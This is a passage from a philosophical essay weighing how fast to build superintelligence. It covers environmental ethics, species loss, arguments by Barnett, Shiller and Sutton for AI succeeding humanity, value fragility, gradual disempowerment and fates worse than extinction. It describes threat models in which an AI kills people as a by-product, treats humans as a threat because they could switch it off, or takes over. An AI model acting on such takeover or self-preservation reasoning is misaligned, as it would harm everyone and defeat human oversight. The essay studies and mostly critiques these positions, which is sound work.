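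Schell would have rejected such a gamble. He argued that once people know a nuclear war might end the species, they should treat that possibility morally as a certainty, because humanity could not recover from extinction. His rule would forbid launching a superintelligence if doing so carried any risk of extinction. But the rule cannot guide a choice in which every option carries some risk. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a century without superintelligence carries a risk of about 9.5%. A launch with a 5% risk would then be safer for the species than a century without one, provided it removed those other dangers. By the one-year rule, delaying the launch for further research might be safer still.

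## The case for the Earth and its living things

Someone who thinks tigers are valuable in themselves will want them to survive whether or not any people are left. People who care only about humans also have good reasons to protect forests, soils and oceans, because humans depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes enlightened anthropocentrism, the view that all our duties concerning the environment come from our duties to people. In most practical cases, the two views lead to the same choices. They differ on whether the survival of other living things would matter in a world without people, which is what a failed launch of superintelligence would produce.

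### The last man

In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, imagined the last survivor of the world's collapse killing, perhaps painlessly, every animal and plant he can reach. Lamb (2018) explains in *The Last Man* that Routley was arguing against the principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man harms no other human, so the principle permits what he does. Routley thought the man was plainly acting wrongly and concluded that the principle, which he considered central to Western ethics, was false. In a companion case, the last people on Earth wipe out the wild animals and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations, which could make their lives more comfortable.

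Philosophers disagree about what else the example proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as an argument that living things are valuable for their own sake. Lamb finds no such commitment in the 1973 paper, which shows at most that some rule forbids the destruction, without establishing the basis for that rule. Routley tentatively suggested forbidding acts that would harm other people if any were there, but he was not satisfied with that either.

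Alternatively, the judgement may be about the man and not the trees. *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill, 1983) describes a rich man who bought a house with a beautiful garden, cut everything down and covered the ground with asphalt. Hill wondered what sort of person would do that. He compares the man to a grandson who fakes devotion to his grandmother for an inheritance and secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may hurt nobody and violate no right, yet it reveals something bad about him. Hill thinks indifference to nature often reveals a lack of humility, or an inability to see anything as important apart from oneself and one's own group.

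We can test this reply by taking the man out of the example. G. E. Moore had done so in 1903, when he asked readers to compare a world of mountains, rivers and sunsets with a world that was one heap of filth, assuming that nobody could ever see either. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. Nobody's character is involved there, so anyone who agrees with him needs some other explanation for that judgment. But Lamb notes that Moore later decided that nothing could be good without some conscious experience in it.

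The reaction to the last man isn't universal either. In *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, Altshuler reports that many of his students see nothing wrong in most versions of the case. He adds that readers may be unable to forget about future generations even when told to, and that they would probably also object if the last man defaced Picasso's *Guernica*. Their objection might then be about beauty, in which case a whale would matter for the same reason a painting does.

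An AI system that killed everyone and then stripped the planet would do much what the last man does, but it would have no human character to criticise. Someone who accepts only the reply about character could still call the people who launched it arrogant, but might struggle to say why the destruction of the forests was bad in itself. Hill's later *Finding Value in Nature* partly answers this by suggesting that virtuous people will generally value nature for its own sake, and so would count its destruction as a reason not to launch the system. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston objects that valuing nature would hardly be a virtue if nature had no value to begin with. The objection is fair, but Rolston still has to explain where that value comes from.

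### The planet, its species and its animals

"Saving the Earth" can mean three different things. Literally, it means saving the planet, which is in no danger from AI or anything else people are likely to build. It can also mean saving life in the broadest sense, which is hard to destroy because bacteria live deep in rock and could outlast the forests by a very long time.

Most environmentalists who speak of protecting living things mean species and ecosystems. The American forester Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that people act rightly when they help keep the community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. Rolston argues that a species usually matters more than any one of its members, because its loss closes off genetic possibilities. He thinks it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly species to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own, even though the butterflies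 might hardly suffer.

Others care about individual animals. The utilitarian Peter Singer holds that only beings that can feel pleasure or pain matter in their own right, so a plant species or a river matters only through its effects on such beings.

These concerns conflict in ordinary conservation work. If deer are destroying a fragile habitat, protecting the ecosystem may require shooting some of them. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott once held that only the good of the whole community has final value, and accepted that this could require a cull. His critics pointed out that humans belong to the community too, and do it far more damage than deer. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the position "environmental fascism". Callicott later accepted that individuals have value of their own and that most duties to human communities come first.

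Suffering in the wild deepens the conflict. A pair of frogs may produce thousands of eggs, but in a stable population only two offspring, on average, survive to breed. The rest starve, dry out or get eaten. If small animals that die young can suffer, a flourishing wetland may contain more misery than happiness, and someone who counts only welfare might not regret its loss. Nobody knows how much a tadpole or an insect feels, so this argument gives reason to doubt that wild nature is good for its inhabitants, but it is much too weak to justify destroying it.

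### Whether nature would be better off without people

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May (2018) argues tentatively that the end of humanity might be both a tragedy and a good thing. People harm other animals, he writes, by changing the climate, taking over habitats and breeding animals for lives of misery in factory farms. He weighs these harms against what only people bring to the planet, such as science, art and wonder at the world.

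To weigh human culture against animal suffering, May asks how many human lives would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. He concludes that human culture cannot justify the amount of suffering people inflict on animals unless animals matter enormously less than people. The extinction he has in mind would come about through people not having children, not through killing, because existing people have much to lose by dying, while people who are never born lose nothing.

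Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replies that May assumes, without arguing for it, that the harm will continue as long as humanity does. Industrial animal farming began within living memory. The article cites Jacy Reese's book *The End of Animal Farming*, which argues that people could stop slaughtering animals altogether within a few hundred years. That would be too late for the animals now on farms, but it would leave a long human future without the largest of May's three harms. May's case therefore depends on a forecast about human behaviour for which he gives little evidence.

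May's accounting is also uneven, because he counts the suffering of animals not yet born heavily against humanity but gives the happiness of people not yet born no separate weight beyond the loss of worthwhile activities. This requires the kind of asymmetry between happiness and misery that defenders of Narveson have found hard to explain. And if most wild lives are bad, the spread of cities and farmland may reduce suffering by leaving fewer wild animals, which would turn one of the harms on his list into a benefit. May grants that animals kill each other in ways people would find cruel, but he thinks human predation is much deeper and more widespread.

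Even someone who agrees with May has little reason to welcome human extinction by AI. It would kill eight billion people who have much to lose, a case he treats separately. If it happened suddenly, billions of caged farm animals would die of thirst and hunger. It would also remove the only species that has ever tried to help wild animals. The most important reason is that nature might not survive either.

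### Whether an AI that killed people would spare the rest

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people mainly as a by-product of using the planet for its own ends. If they are right, forests and grassland would be no safer than people. This belief is part of the background to their demand for a global ban. Bostrom reports that they want it to cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms.

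Waste heat from machines could be enough to do the damage. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Machines that used sixty times as much would warm the planet roughly as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If their energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, they would reach that point in about six years and go far past it soon afterwards. Solar power would add less heat, but it would take up land or sea.

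Things might not go this far. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could work in space would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. But it would start here, where the nearest materials are, and to accept even this small loss it would need to care at least slightly about living things, perhaps because it had learnt from human writing or found ecosystems worth studying. A system like that might well spare people too.

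Nature is more likely to outlast humans in two other cases. An AI system might treat humans, but not forests, as a threat because humans could switch it off or build a rival. Or it might be able to release a lethal pathogen but not to maintain power stations and factories afterwards, so it would stop working soon after its victims died. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely these cases are compared with the loss of the whole biosphere.

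### What follows for pace

Building advanced AI more slowly does nothing to stop the loss of species already under way. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated that about a million of some eight million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. That estimate depends heavily on insects, which make up most animal species. IPBES tentatively put the threatened share of insects at 10%, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites reviews that put it at nearly half. Critics objected that the best-known of those reviews had searched for studies of decline, so it would have missed many stable or growing populations.

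The one-year rule gives a rough comparison of these losses with the danger of a launch. If all of the million species disappeared over a century, about 0.125% of species would be lost each year. A high estimate is that half of all species would disappear in that time, or 0.5% a year. Suppose the catastrophe risk is 20%, a year of research removes a tenth of it, and any launch that does not destroy nature ends the losses at once. The table shows how far the risk to nature would have to fall to justify waiting a year.

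| Chance that an AI which kills everyone also destroys nature | Fall in the risk to nature after a year of research | Fall needed if 0.125% of species disappear each year | Fall needed if 0.5% disappear each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 points | 0.10 points | 0.40 points |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.12 points | 0.49 points |

Waiting is better in three of the four cases. If a failed launch would certainly destroy nature, the best wait is about 27 years at the lower rate of species loss and 14 years at the higher rate. Launching immediately is better only if species are disappearing quickly and a hostile AI would probably leave nature alone. But the calculation then counts a launch that kills everyone and spares the forests as a success, which few people who call themselves environmentalists would accept.

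The numbers are much less certain than they look. A threatened species may survive for centuries, and a count of species leaves out shrinking populations and collapsing ecosystems. It is also optimistic to assume that a launch would end the losses, and that assumption favors launching sooner. A superintelligence under human control might restore nature by producing food on far less land, since farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, most of it for livestock. But it might equally serve a richer, longer-lived population that wanted more of everything. The catastrophe risk covers only human survival, so safety research could bring it close to zero without improving the outcome for other species.

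Restoration could also disappoint people who value what is already here. A superintelligence might rebuild a lost species from preserved DNA, but many species will vanish before anyone has collected a sample or even named them. Rolston respects the natural processes that produced a species as well as the species itself, so he would have reason to see a rebuilt one as a poor substitute. On his view, delaying superintelligence means losses that later technology may be unable to reverse, but a failed launch could destroy everything those processes have produced.

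For someone who counts animals' welfare, the main harm from delay is to farmed animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, so if launching superintelligence would end factory farming at once, a ten-year delay would mean more than 800 billion further deaths, many of them after miserable lives. Bostrom includes widespread animal suffering among the harms of forgoing superintelligence. But cheap substitutes for meat may arrive without it, and an AI that carried out its owners' wishes might make factory farming cheaper and more widespread. Whether speed helps these animals depends mostly on what people want when the AI arrives, which campaigners can try to change during a delay.

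## The case for human values, with or without humans

Someone who wants friendship, curiosity and justice to survive does not have to care whether humans or machines carry them on. She may worry less than others about AI replacing humanity, and more about an AI launch that kills nobody but leaves people with no influence over the world around them.

### Replacing people and emptying the world

A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who later co-founded an AI company, starts from this difference in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where "unaligned" means AI systems that do not share human preferences. *Astronomical Waste*, which ranks a tiny reduction in existential risk above almost any gain in speed, compares a full universe with an empty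 one. Barnett argues that if AI replaces people, the comparison is between two civilizations. Anyone who wants the greatest total happiness then needs a reason to think the human one would contain more of it.

He finds the usual reasons weak. Aligned and unaligned systems would learn from similar human data, so he sees no reason why only the aligned ones would be conscious. He also doesn't think people would use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy minds. Few people want to do that, and when people create conscious creatures in large numbers, they mostly do it for food. He expects people who controlled aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families.

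Barnett also argues that the standard case for a long delay depends on a preference for our own species, which he calls human species preservationism. If total happiness doesn't justify the delay, he doubts that concern for people now alive does. They would miss out on wealth and medicine, and he thinks delay probably harms them unless the chance of extinction is above about one in three. A human species preservationist would put off a cure for ageing by a century, and so let billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist, meaning that it favours beings for belonging to a particular species. In later debate he added that every human generation dies and leaves the world to others who do not fully share its values. He isn't sure that replacement by AI would be much worse than that, although he thinks it would be terrible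 for everyone alive to be killed.

Barnett has found a real gap in the usual argument, but doubt about which civilization would be better isn't enough to defeat the case for delay. On Bostrom's figures for a billion-year future, lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. If an AI civilization were 90% as good as a human one, replacement would lose only a tenth as much, and the same reduction in risk would be worth a million years. At 99.99%, it would be worth a thousand. Barnett's argument therefore requires the AI civilization to be at least as good on average, and even a slight reason to think it would be worse would again justify delay.

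People who are unsure also have a reason to keep their options open. One commenter on the article argued that humanity could hand over to AI later if that turned out to be best, but could not take the world back afterwards. Barnett replied that this option is worth having only if the people in charge would use it well, and he saw no reason to trust human values that far. He is right that an option nobody would ever use is worthless. But people have widened their moral concern before, for example by abolishing slavery, so there is some chance that they would recognise a worthy successor, and building an unaligned system now gives up that chance.

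His account of motives also leaves out the possibility of opposing replacement in order to protect love, art or fairness, whoever has them. Someone with this aim need not want the greatest total happiness or care about *Homo sapiens* as a biological category. Others agree with Frick that humanity is valuable in itself. Barnett's critics can hold either view for reasons unrelated to genes.

### Succession as a goal

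Some writers have welcomed the idea that AI will replace people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to inherit human culture but not human genes, and thought people should be proud of them, as parents are of children who surpass them.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people have a strong reason to give later generations a much better world if this requires only a fairly small sacrifice. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. Such beings could have better lives than humans, so he concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction and leave them the planet's resources.

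Even someone who accepts this conclusion has a reason to wait, because the argument assumes that people can choose their successors' traits. Developers cannot yet do that reliably, and a launch that went wrong would produce successors nobody had chosen. The argument also assumes that replacing humans would do little harm, which might be true if people gradually stopped having children but not if a machine killed eight billion of them.

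Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no authority can act for the whole of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He suggested that people could regard these beings as their offspring and be proud of them. But even if succession is inevitable, it isn't necessarily good, and people who expect it can still disagree about whether it should happen in ten years or five hundred. They can also object to handing over power before the successors are ready for it.

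Some supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, claim no special loyalty to biological life. They value the growth of intelligence or complexity for its own sake, which is a strange thing to do. Conquest, slavery and factory farming all depended on one group's greater technological power, and this view makes it hard to explain why those practices were wrong.

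### How much a successor must share with us

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known reply to optimism about successors. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. He hopes for a future of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he argues that it would exist only if something wanted it to.

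Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one value and leaves the rest. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery or love but not care whether it had discovered or loved anything, so it would produce the feelings directly. A third might make real discoveries without valuing experience, and nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks evolution gave people their particular kind of boredom by accident, and that most artificial minds would explore only until they had a good enough plan and then repeat it.

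Suppose, for illustration, that a good future needs ten separate values and an AI system has a 90% chance of acquiring each. If the chances are independent, the system has about a 35% chance of acquiring all ten. At 99% each, that rises to about 90%. The argument depends on how many values are essential, how reliably a system learns them, and whether it tends to learn them together. A system that learns about friendship from human writing will probably learn about boredom there too.

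Barnett relies on that last possibility. He expects systems that learn from human data to end up with preferences close to human ones, and doesn't think they are likely to become paperclip collectors, the standard example of AI with a pointless goal. He also points out that people get real satisfaction from odd goals. In his view, wanting a luxury watch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, and a being that enjoyed making paperclips might have a good life.

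Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is less hopeful. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his suggestion that people who trust their AI descendants are thinking of them as children, when they could just as well think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe in pursuit of its own version of profit. A company has human staff and customers, and its documents are full of human concepts, but that doesn't make it pursue what people want.

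Christiano also distinguishes whether a being's welfare matters from whether people should be glad to see it in charge. It would be wrong to torture a tyrant, because he can feel pain, but people have no obligation to let him rule. Similarly, people could owe kindness to an AI system and still refuse to let it decide the future.

As an example of a good successor, Christiano imagines humans simulating the evolution of a whole civilization, then revealing the real world to it and handing over control. The humans might do this only if the simulated people seemed decent, for example if they would have taken the same chance on someone else. Such successors would be unaligned because nobody had designed them to do what humans want. But they would presumably know love, curiosity and fairness, so the example gives little support to trusting minds that lack these things. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part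 2)...or, The Good Successor* reports that Christiano still thinks achieving aligned AI would be better.

The fragility argument also applies to differences between people, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in his essays on otherness and control. People's values differ, so if a small difference is enough to make the future worthless once a powerful mind pursues its goals to the limit, a future that one person designed might look worthless to her neighbour. Anyone who takes the argument seriously should therefore worry about human rulers who control superintelligent AI, as well as about AI itself.

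People with different values can normally live together because none of them controls everything. They trade, vote and leave each other alone. Carlsmith thinks the same habits should shape how people treat AI systems, which may deserve gentleness as well as caution. But he warns against assuming that AI systems will return goodwill. His example is Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears he lived among in Alaska and was killed and eaten by one.

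The economist Robin Hanson doubts that delay would keep human values safe. Values change from one generation to the next, and most people in medieval Europe would have been horrified by modern views on religion and sex. He thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear that our descendants will be different from us. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also cites his warning that "cultural drift" could do catastrophic harm, because cultures now face less pressure to drop habits that make people worse off.

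Human values have usually changed slowly, though, because each generation shares its biology and most of its upbringing with the one before. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of what its parents cared about. After 14 generations, or roughly 400 years, a little under half would be left. A 20-year delay is shorter than a generation, so less than 5% would be lost under this assumption, while a launch that went badly might destroy nearly everything at once. Drift is a reason not to wait for centuries in the hope of preserving today's values exactly, but it matters little for the delays now under discussion.

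### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Machines could write symphonies and prove theorems without feeling anything. Bostrom calls a rich civilization with no conscious beings a "Disneyland with no children". Many people would think such a future no better than an empty one.

Barnett thinks this is unlikely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He reasons that if consciousness arose separately in the two lineages, it is probably not a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, and a computer could handle information the same way. He adds that on some versions of utilitarianism, satisfying a being's preferences is good even if the being isn't conscious.

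Other theories are less favourable to machines. Integrated information theory implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. The octopus may not persuade a sceptic either. One commenter on Barnett's article argued that if superintelligence is mainly the ability to find the best route to a goal, evolution may have given animals joy and curiosity for other reasons, and a machine could do without them. Talking to the system would not show whether it had feelings, because a system that had learnt from human writing could describe them either way.

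This doubt weakens the idea that the two civilizations are equally good on average. If there is a 50% chance that the machines would feel nothing, and a world without feeling is worth nothing, an AI civilization has to be twice as good as a human one in the remaining cases to match it on average. It might be, since digital minds could far outnumber biological ones. But people who stayed in control could create digital minds too, and could first try to find out whether such minds feel anything.

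### Taking the human side

In making the charge of speciesism, Barnett assumes that it is wrong to favour humans for being human. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this assumption in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He thought that nothing, including humans, is important to the universe. In his view, all our judgements of importance, including that animals should not suffer, come from a human point of view, and there is no higher point of view from which to call it biased.

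Williams also denied that favouring humans is like racism. Racists have usually felt they had to invent other reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, because skin colour is obviously not a reason for treating someone badly. But people offer "She's a human being" as a complete reason for helping a stranger, and it needs no such support.

Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude that the world would be better without humans as they are now. Someone who had learnt to regard all loyalty to the species as prejudice might feel bound to help the aliens. Williams thought it natural to ask that person which side he was on.

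Barnett suggests testing such arguments by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they still sound acceptable. The test shows that loyalty alone cannot justify everything people might do to protect their own group, such as torturing conscious machines. But it would be reasonable for North Americans to ask to go on living, and to keep a say in how they live, even if their replacements would be happier. One critic of Barnett added that people have obligations to later generations, partly because they inherited so much from earlier ones, and may have no right to give away the future of those who come after them.

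Williams's defence works better as a reason to refuse replacement than as a guide to how much to sacrifice to avoid it. Someone who sides with humans can still wonder whether that means siding with the people who will die during a delay or the people who would be born after it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The survival of the species would not be enough to protect human values if people lost all influence over events. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss could happen gradually, without any AI system rebelling or even seeking power. They call it gradual disempowerment.

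The argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to employ people and make things people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less power as customers. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, so managers might hand over decisions even if none of them liked where this was heading.

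Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who pushes the public too far risks an uprising. If a state drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police, it would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, which often give their people little say. The comparison is informative but not conclusive, because Norway found oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived, which suggests that it matters whether the institutions come first.

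In the past, when a belief ruined its followers, fewer people were left to spread it. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. They could also produce stories, arguments and companions that hold people's attention without doing them any good.

Trying to fix one of these systems can put more strain on another. If people lose their jobs, the government can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But people then live on government payments, and because the government no longer depends on them, they have less power to object if the payments stop.

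Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people remain rich by today's standards but control less and less of what happens, much as Indigenous artists in North America may do remarkable work while their cultures have little influence on the states around them. In the more severe one, machines outbid humans for land and energy until some people cannot afford to live. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity will hand over control in a way that leads to its extinction, with the last people probably dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, and most of the steps it assumes have never happened.

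People might lose power even if they own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost its power to entrepreneurs. The example is an imperfect warning, since many aristocrats stayed rich and comfortable, and someone who counts only years of life might call that a success.

Aligned AI might also warn people about what was happening and help them agree on a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They worry that each system could do exactly what its own user asked while competition between users made everyone worse off. Fishing fleets can empty a sea in the same way, but people have sometimes solved such problems by agreeing on limits, and better advisers might make this easier.

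*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or a financial crash could slow the investment that AI depends on, and people who could still vote might demand a halt. Such interruptions would give people time to react, though they could also bring to power leaders who would use AI to stay there.

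Barnett sees a similar process as mostly benign. He expects unaligned systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of seizing power, and he thinks people would gain from the trade. Both accounts may be right for a time, since people can grow richer through trade with AI for decades while making a smaller and smaller share of decisions. The danger comes later, if people need something that whoever holds most of the economic power has no reason to provide.

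### Fates worse than extinction

Some futures in which everyone survives would be worse than no future. A government with machine police and no need for workers could keep a population in servitude for as long as the machines lasted. Human tyrannies have ended partly because tyrants die and guards change sides, and AI could remove both weaknesses. This could happen even if the AI was perfectly obedient, because it might obey a dictator.

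A count of deaths misses such outcomes, and a count of life-years may treat them as a triumph. The tables in Bostrom's paper that adjust for quality of life assume that life after a launch is at least as good as it is now. Suppose instead that there is a chance y of 1,400 years in servitude, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, and a chance x of immediate death. Launching now then beats never launching when

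1,400(1 − x − y) − 1,400y > 40,

or when x + 2y is below about 97%. Each percentage point of servitude counts as much as two points of extinction. If a year of servitude were ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, it would count as much as eleven, and a 9% chance of it would be enough to rule out the launch even if there were no risk of death.

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) argued that a superintelligence might build vast numbers of simpler minds to work for it. Pain teaches animals what to avoid, and some of these minds might feel it for the same reason. They, rather than humans, might then be the main victims. An AI system that didn't care about their suffering, or cared only about humans, would have no reason to prevent it.

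Because of these dangers, some progress in safety could do harm. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep people alive, but one that had learnt a distorted version of human values might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Researchers who brought a system's values close to human ones without getting them right could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely. No one knows how common such near misses would be, but the possibility is a reason to check a system's values before launching it, and to be wary of counting every drop in the risk of extinction as a gain.

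### What this means for pace

Bostrom's timing paper sets aside digital minds with moral status, along with aliens and theology, as "arcane" matters. Including digital minds can make the best date for building advanced AI earlier or later.

Suppose someone cares only about the long-term future and values a good human future at 100%. Suppose also that launching now carries a 20% risk that AI replaces humanity, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilization altogether, and that any launch removes those dangers, even if AI takes over. The table shows how much a year of research must lower the 20% risk to justify waiting, depending on how good the AI's civilization would be.

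| Value of the future after AI replaces humanity | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait |
|---|---|
| −100% (as bad as a human future is good) | 0.03 points |
| 0% (no better than an empty world) | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 0.18 points |
| 90% | 1.0 point |
| 95% | 2.0 points |
| 99% | 10 points |

If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, the risk falls by two percentage points. Waiting is then worthwhile unless the AI civilization would be worth more than about 95% of a human one. If AI successors would be that valuable, moving fast would be much safer, because even a failed launch would protect the future from a disaster that left nobody at all. People who think only that AI systems might have some value should still want to wait.

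The danger of losing influence is a reason to wait longer. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a further 15% chance of leaving them alive but permanently powerless. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who counts only years of life considers just the 5% risk, and launches at once if research reduces it by a tenth each year. Someone who wants human values to survive counts both outcomes as total losses, so she considers the full 20% risk. With the same background danger of 0.1% a year, her best wait is about 29 years if research reduces both risks by a tenth each year. If research reduces only the risk of death, her best wait is about 17 years, and a launch at that point still has a nearly 16% chance of one loss or the other.

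So delay helps her mainly if people use it to strengthen institutions as well as study AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and measures of how much influence people still have, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

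A pause just before launch, which Bostrom recommends in many cases, may come too late to protect human values. Gradual disempowerment has no single launch date and could be well under way before anyone builds a superintelligence, as firms and governments hand over one decision after another to systems that each seem safe enough.

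## What people say and show they care about

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Bostrom that counting years of life misses much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. If he is right, counting years gives the wrong answer even for the people whose years are counted. A 60-year-old who would give up ten years of her life to keep humanity going has more to lose from a risky launch than her life expectancy suggests, even if we leave out everyone not yet born. Kulveit made the same objection to the comparison with heart surgery. A real patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen his life because he wants to be sure of seeing his daughter's wedding next month.

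Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and addressed each separately. His paper already discusses care for children. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that most people already use technology and live under institutions they do not understand. That is fair, but people who want to understand a decision often also want a say in it, which an explanation doesn't give them. Bostrom said the wish that the world should not end belonged in an analysis of which launch dates minimise existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

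This last reply wrongly treats the wish for humanity to continue as part of an impersonal analysis. In an impersonal analysis, how bad extinction is depends on how many people would have lived later and how well. In Kulveit's objection, it depends on how much people now alive want humanity to continue, and it would be zero if they did not want that at all. How many years of her own life a person values as much as humanity's continuation is a fact about her, however many people would live later. Bostrom could therefore have added it to his model without leaving the person-affecting view.

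A person's wish about humanity may be part of her preferences but not her welfare, and life expectancy would then misstate only what she wants. But public institutions often respect such wishes. Courts enforce wills even though the dead gain nothing from it, and a government that respects someone's wishes about her house has some reason to respect her wishes about humanity.

### Care for parents, children and people not yet born

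Bostrom says that care for older and younger relatives roughly cancels out, which is true when the care is mutual. Suppose a grandmother of 80, her daughter of 50 and her granddaughter of 20 each give their own interests a weight of 1 and each of the other two women's interests a weight of a half. Each woman's interests then have a total weight of 2. Because the three count equally, as they would if all were selfish, the best launch date for the family stays the same.

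Suppose that all three also give a weight of a half to the child the granddaughter hopes to have. The child's interests get 1.5 out of a total of 7.5, or a fifth. The child gives no weight to anyone, because the count includes only the preferences of people who exist. Someone who has not been born cannot die of old age during a delay, but a failed launch would prevent the child from ever living. The child's fifth of the weight therefore counts entirely towards caution. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes the same objection on his own behalf in *Full speed ahead!*. He cares about future generations, and an argument about how living people care for each other leaves that concern out.

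Even among the living, parents' and children's concern for each other cancels out only if children care about their parents as much as their parents care about them. Parents commonly make larger sacrifices for their children than grown children make for them, and most inheritances pass from old to young. If that reflects how much they care, the best date moves later. Bostrom claims only that these concerns might roughly cancel, and he notes a small effect that would also move the date later. If the old are worse off and their wishes get extra weight for that reason, some of that weight passes to the younger people they love.

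### Evidence from behaviour

Two readers of the paper argued on LessWrong about an empirical question: how much people care about those who will live later. One thought that most people care mainly about themselves and their living family and friends. On that view, a count of life-years would be close to what people want. He cited falling birth rates, people's discounting of the future in their personal finances, and decades of rising carbon emissions. The other replied that climate policies have time horizons of decades, and rules for nuclear waste have horizons of hundreds of years. He also predicted that almost any politician would be horrified by universal infertility, the case Scheffler took from *The Children of Men*.

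Falling birth rates show that many people want fewer children than their grandparents had, or cannot afford as many as they want, but not that people are indifferent to whether humanity continues. One couple's decision makes no noticeable difference to that. Extinction through small families would also be very slow. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children instead of the 2.1 or so that keep a population steady, it would take roughly 800 years for the population to fall from eight billion to a million. A couple who stop at one child can reasonably assume that other people will have children, but an AI catastrophe would make that assumption false.

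People who save too little for retirement seem to care less about their own distant future than about today, and they may care even less about strangers in 2300. But if we discount the future for this reason, we must also discount the 1,400 years that a successful launch would give them. When those years were discounted at 3% a year, the highest risk at which launching now beat never launching fell from 97% to 44%. The reader cited discounting to defend the count of life-years, but it weakens the case for speed that the count supports.

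Weak climate action is better evidence, because it shows what people do when protecting later generations requires sacrifice. But each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions and gets only part of the benefit, so people can fail to act together on a goal that nearly all of them share. Climate change also differs from extinction, because under most forecasts it makes future people's lives worse but does not prevent those people from existing. Long-term rules for nuclear waste have the same limitation. They suggest that governments accept some duty not to poison later generations, but they presuppose that those generations will exist, so they don't show how much anyone wants them to exist. The rules are also fairly cheap, and people who live near a waste site want them for their own protection.

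The second reader thought governments otherwise pay so little attention to the distant future because they cannot predict it. He considered extinction an exception, because a country whose people are all dead certainly has no future. Unpredictability may well be part of the explanation, but indifference would produce the same short-sighted policies, so we cannot tell from the policies which explanation is right. His prediction about infertility is more relevant, and psychologists have tested something similar.

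### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

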